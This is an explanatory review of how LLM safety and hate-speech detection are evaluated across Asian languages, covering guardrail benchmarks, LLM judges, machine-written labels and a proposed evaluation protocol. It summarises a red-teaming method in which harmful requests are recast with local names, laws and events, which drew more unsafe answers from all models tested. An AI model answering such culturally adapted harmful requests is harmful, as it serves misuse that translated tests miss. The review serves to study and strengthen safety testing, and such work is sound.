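A test item can keep its meaning in translation and still end up with the wrong label. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of chatbots in ten languages by government AI institutes. One request, meant to test for copyright violations, concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The annotators of the Cantonese version applied Canadian law, under which the request was lawful because the copyright had expired in 2016.

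Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, put translated and native items side by side in English and seven languages of Southeast Asia. They tested guardrail models, so the items are requests to a chatbot and its answers, not users' posts. The benchmark has three parts:

- **General items** come from English benchmarks. Google Translate produced a first version, which native speakers edited.
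- **Local topics** are requests that native speakers wrote about their own countries, such as festivals or public figures. They wrote them in pairs, one safe and one harmful, on the same subject.
- **Local taboos** are requests for texts about things people should not do in a given country. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and four annotators labelled each request and answer.

The scores below are averages of the published results for 24 systems on requests and 20 on answers. They measure how well a system ranks harmful items above safe ones across all thresholds (the area under the precision–recall curve, out of 100). Random guessing would score about the percentage of harmful items, shown in the last column.

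| | English | Southeast Asian languages | Harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, general | 88 | 82 | 58% |
| Requests, local topics | 95 | 88 | 50% |
| Requests, local taboos | 52 | 46 | 22% |
| Answers, general | 83 | 78 | 42% |
| Answers, local taboos | 62 | 56 | 38% |

The systems did well on local topics, so an unfamiliar festival or politician causes them little trouble when the intent is clear. They did much worse on taboos. Translation cannot be the main reason, because their scores there were almost as low in English.

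However, the drop of 36 points on requests exaggerates the difficulty. The taboo set contains far fewer harmful requests, so the score from guessing would also be 36 points lower. The drop of 21 points on answers is a fairer comparison because the two sets contain similar shares of harmful answers. Even this figure depends on how the researchers treated borderline cases. They used the label "sensitive" for items that might upset some people and for items without a clear majority, such as criticism of Thailand's royal family. They counted "sensitive" answers as harmful, and these make up about 85% of the "harmful" answers in the taboo set. A system could interpret such an answer correctly and still reasonably let it through.

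Tasawong and colleagues also told three models to consider the norms of the country concerned. With this instruction, Gemma-SEA-LION, which had extra training on Southeast Asian text, scored 7.3 points higher on taboo requests in the local languages. Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.7 points lower and GPT-4o 1.5 points lower. This fits the theory that a general cue helps mainly when the model already has the relevant knowledge.

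Choi, Lim and Kim (2026), in *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, made the comparison with matched pairs. For each of four languages, they took 500 harmful English requests and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce a direct translation of each, plus a version that kept the intent but used local people, laws and events. Four open models answered both versions. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer broke a safety policy and rated the cultural depth of the requests from 0 to 3.

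| Language | Unsafe answers, translated | Unsafe answers, adapted | Depth, translated | Depth, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 29% | 38% | 0.04 | 1.74 |
| Japanese | 26% | 34% | 0.42 | 1.89 |
| Thai | 36% | 48% | 0.07 | 1.40 |
| Khmer | 52% | 60% | 0.15 | 2.51 |

Adapted requests led to more unsafe answers than translated ones in all 16 combinations of language and model, by an average of 9.3 percentage points. A safety test that used only translations would have made every model look safer than it was. The cause is less certain, because the adapted requests were also more specific and more plausible. In Japanese, they scored 4.4 out of 5 for plausibility, while the translations scored 2.8. Testing English requests rewritten with equally specific American details would show how much of the gap comes from culture.

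### Functional tests

Functional tests, which check one ability at a time, show which kinds of sentence a system gets wrong. Researchers write a template such as "We respect [group]", and software fills in the names of different groups. Researchers also write harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as one that quotes an insult to condemn it.

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the English test suite HateCheck to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. LLMs translated 655 templates covering 22 functional tests, and native translators edited the results. Local experts in sociology and linguistics chose the target groups and common slurs. Three native speakers then labelled 16,415 of the finished sentences. The researchers kept the 13,579 that all three gave the intended label and none marked as unnatural or dependent on missing context.

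OpenAI's o3 did best, with F1 scores from 0.80 in Thai to 0.89 in Indonesian. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored between 0.59 and 0.72. Most models handled direct threats and slurs well but did badly on negated hate and worst on counter-speech. Fine-tuning on social media posts helped in many cases, raising Gemma's F1 in Thai from 0.77 to 0.82. But accuracy on counter-speech often remained below chance, probably because the training posts contained few examples of it.

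The suite barely tests allusion or cultural inversion. Its templates began in English, so they cannot include an insult with no English counterpart. The researchers also left out reclaimed slurs because they found no equivalents in these languages, and requiring unanimous labels removes contested sentences. A high score would show that a system can handle negation and quotation, but not that it knows the culture.

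Ng and colleagues also had an LLM write 19,802 more colloquial test sentences. Producing tests this way is cheap, but a sentence can be fluent and still not test the intended ability. Native speakers checked 100 sentences per language, and 72% met all the criteria. In Indonesian, only 47% tested the intended ability.

### When a model is the judge

Researchers often ask an LLM to decide whether another system's output is harmful, because human judgements are slow and expensive. The evidence on these judges is mixed. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's safety labels with those of 18 bilingual annotators on 3,000 outputs, mostly in South Asian languages, and found a kappa of about 0.64. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), the majority vote of three judge models matched human labels about 94% of the time. That sample had equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so chance agreement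 was 50% and kappa would be about 0.88.

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports agreement typically above 85%, but lower and more variable in Igbo. In the joint government test, the judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in Swahili. The amount of text available in a language therefore does not reliably predict whether a judge will work. The judge often accepted an answer because it opened with a warning, even though harmful information followed.

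Translating the material for the judge can itself change the verdict. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared a judge's labels for the same texts in the original language and in English translation, and found that they matched in 72% to 90% of cases, depending on the language. For texts in Igbo and Swahili, the judge gave more "harmful" labels after translation. English translations of the same text from two systems received the same label only 73% to 90% of the time, so some of the instability comes from wording alone, as in the Urdu experiment.

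LLM judges are especially unreliable on cultural sensitivity. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models assess chatbot answers in English and in translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Each model answered yes-or-no questions on six criteria, including whether the chatbot refused the request and whether its answer was culturally sensitive. On requests about violence and similar harms, agreement among the judges (Krippendorff's alpha) was at least 0.89 on refusal in every language, but between −0.04 and 0.03 on cultural sensitivity, no better than chance.

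Individual judges also changed their assessment of cultural sensitivity from one language to another. Gemma 3 gave the same judgement 77% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.02 because one judgement was so common. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Flash's explanations in English and Hindi and found that it sometimes looked for any mention of culture and sometimes for stereotypes or discrimination. The criterion was partly responsible, because the judges had to decide whether an answer considered cultural cues, and many of the answers about violence were refusals, to which that question hardly applies. A narrower question, such as "Does the answer assume that all Indonesians are Muslim?", might produce more consistent judgements.

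*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual research. Of these, 26 used GPT models as judges, 15 relied on a single model family, and eight did not check the judge directly. Some researchers who did check the judge did so only in English, where a check was least needed. A follow-up to the government test, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), used two judges and translated their instructions.

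### When a model writes the labels

Evaluation becomes circular when a model supplies the labels used to test it or a similar model. Gemini's labels for the Persian benchmark of 1,200 posts carry this risk. So does the Arabic safety test in MBZUAI's *Testing LLMs safety in Arabic from two perspectives* (2025), where GPT-4o judged the answers of five models and ranked its own as the safest. Its answers may well have been the safest, but without another judge or human labels, nobody can tell how much of its lead came from being judged by its own standards.

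An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Model A writes the labels for a test and labels 80% of the posts correctly. Model B labels 85% correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to A's. Model C labels 80% correctly, but it comes from the same family as A and shares three-quarters of its mistakes with A.

| | Correct by human labels | Correct by A's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 100% |
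| Model B | 85% | 71% |
| Model C | 80% | 90% |

The best model ranks last because answers are scored against A's. B loses a point whenever it is right and A is wrong, and C gains one whenever it repeats A's mistake. A larger test would produce the same wrong ranking and make it look more certain.

Machine-written labels in training data matter less if people label the test. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, generated about 870,000 training examples per language. An LLM labelled each one ten times, which averages out random variation but not consistent mistakes. Thirty-two native speakers checked samples and rated about 8% as poor in both writing and labelling. The largest resulting guardrail model still scored higher than every rival on SEA-SafeguardBench, where human annotators decided the labels. Much the same team built the models and the benchmark, so a test by another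 group would be stronger evidence.

### How an average hides errors

Even with perfect labels, a single score can hide errors, as with Meta's 13% average. Suppose a platform tests a system on 10,000 posts, of which 200 contain religious terms and break no rule. If the system wrongly removes 60 of those 200, it fails on 30% of them, but these errors lower its overall accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

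| | Posts | Wrong decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts with religious terms | 200 | 60 | 70% |
| All other posts | 9,800 | 490 | 95% |
| Total | 10,000 | 550 | 94.5% |

The system wrongly removed nearly a third of the religious posts, but this lowered its overall accuracy by only 0.6 points, from the 95.1% it would have reached with no mistakes on those posts.

A separate row for religious posts solves this only if it contains enough posts. With 200 posts, the margin of error on the 30% removal rate is about 6 percentage points in either direction. With 20, it would be about 20 points, and the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. The number of posts needed is roughly

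n = 3.84 × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected error rate and m the margin of error. For a rate of 30% and a margin of 5 points, n is about 320.

### An evaluation protocol

No study discussed here meets every requirement, but their strengths and mistakes suggest how to design a better one.

1. **Fix the rule and the categories.** Before collecting any posts, the researchers write down the platform's rule, the dialects to cover and the kinds of expression to report separately. These should include allusion, sacred vocabulary, reclaimed slurs, insults that look like respect, and counter-speech.

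2. **Sample native posts in two ways.** One sample is random, as in half of ParsHate. The other deliberately includes more of the rare expressions, and the researchers record each post's chance of selection so that they can correct for it. Suppose 20,000 of a million posts contain religious terms. The researchers read 1,000 of these and find 10 that the system wrongly passed, then read 1,000 of the other 980,000 and find two. The estimates are 10 × 20 = 200 misses among the religious posts and 2 × 980 = 1,960 among the rest. Most of the missed abuse is outside the religious posts, but that estimate rests on two posts, so the random sample would have to be much larger.

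3. **Recruit annotators from the community.** They should know the dialect and include different ages, genders and religious views, as well as members of the groups that posts attack. At least five people label each post without consulting one another. They answer two questions separately: what the post means, and whether it breaks the rule. The first tests knowledge and the second also involves norms. If they discuss a post afterwards, the researchers keep both the original and the revised answers.

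4. **Keep the disagreement.** The published data should include every annotator's label, as MuDAS does, and results for unanimous and contested posts should appear separately. On contested posts, a fair standard is whether the system agrees with the other annotators as often as one annotator does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a statistical procedure for deciding whether an LLM can replace human annotators, using only a modest number of labelled examples.

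5. **Test every method on the same posts.** The system labels each original and its translation, first with a short prompt, then with a detailed one, and then with a retrieved note. It also labels the original and translation shown together. Bilingual annotators judge some of the translations alone, and paraphrases of the originals serve as a control.

6. **Keep the comparison fair.** Researchers choose prompts and thresholds on separate posts. Tasawong and colleagues found that two guardrail models had their best F1 at a threshold of about 0.1, far from the usual 0.5, so a fixed threshold can make a good system look bad. The notes must not include explanations written for the test posts themselves, as Mod-Guide's collection did. Each run should also be repeated, because a model can answer the same question differently.

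7. **Report both kinds of error.** For each dialect and kind of expression, the results should give the rates of false positives and false negatives, with margins of error.

8. **Test again after every change.** A new model, prompt or translation system calls for a new test. One set of posts stays the same and unpublished, so that results are comparable and developers cannot train on it. A second set contains posts from recent months, which tests whether the system can handle new codes.

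Using the same posts throughout also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a system labels 500 originals and their translations. It gets both versions right for 400 posts, only the original for 45, only the translation for 25, and neither for 30. Accuracy is 89% on originals and 85% on translations. McNemar's test uses only the posts on which the two results differ:

(45 − 25)² / (45 + 25) ≈ 5.7

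A difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time if the two methods were equally good. With two separate samples of 500 posts and the same accuracies, the figure would be about 6%.

### Cost, prejudice and majority norms

A large platform could afford to collect and label the posts needed for such a benchmark. Three dialects and four kinds of expression, with 320 permitted and 320 violating posts for each combination, add up to 7,680 posts. If five annotators spend a minute on each, labelling takes 640 hours and costs about US$11,500 at the US$18 an hour that Tasawong and colleagues paid. Accepting a margin of error of 10 points instead of 5 would cut both the number of posts and the labelling cost by three-quarters. Finding enough rare expressions would cost more than labelling them. Even with enough money, it is not always possible to find qualified annotators. Tasawong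 and colleagues found nobody who met their requirements for Brunei, Cambodia, Laos or East Timor.

Annotators bring their own prejudices, even when they belong to the culture in question. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) warns that annotators unfamiliar with a subject may rely on stereotypes, and cites work in which people with lived experience of a topic judged texts differently from graduate students without it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* cites a study in which amateurs labelled more text as hate than experts did, even after both groups had been trained. The 50 annotators of SEA-SafeguardBench were all students at leading universities who had passed an English test, so they may not share the views of older or less educated people in their countries.

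*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) treats each annotation as a valid expression of the annotator's perspective rather than an error. This approach does not suit cases where the annotator missed a reference. Asking annotators what a text means, separately from whether it is harmful, can identify these cases. It can also show when an annotator understands an insult but excuses it because of its target.

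The hardest objection is that a community's majority may outvote the people whom a post targets, as the men in MuDAS could outvote the women. A system then earns a point for allowing a post that the targeted people find hateful. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that 42.6% of the annotator disagreement in HateXplain concerned the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts. Neither soft labels nor a separate output for each annotator recovered what the majority vote had discarded. The test itself should therefore report how often a system agrees with members of the targeted group, and its builders should recruit enough of them that no one person has to represent the whole group.

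A benchmark that relies on national law instead of majority opinion is still not neutral. Ng and colleagues used national legislation to guide their choice of which groups to protect. Their tests include people living with HIV in the Philippines and Vietnam, but the Indonesian tests omit disabled people. SEA-SafeguardBench also requires a text to suit a country's traditions and regulations, and its guidelines use a letter to Thailand's king that criticises the government as an example of "sensitive" content. A platform that wants to protect such criticism can still use the annotators' explanations of what a post means, but it would need its own rule for deciding whether the post may stay up.
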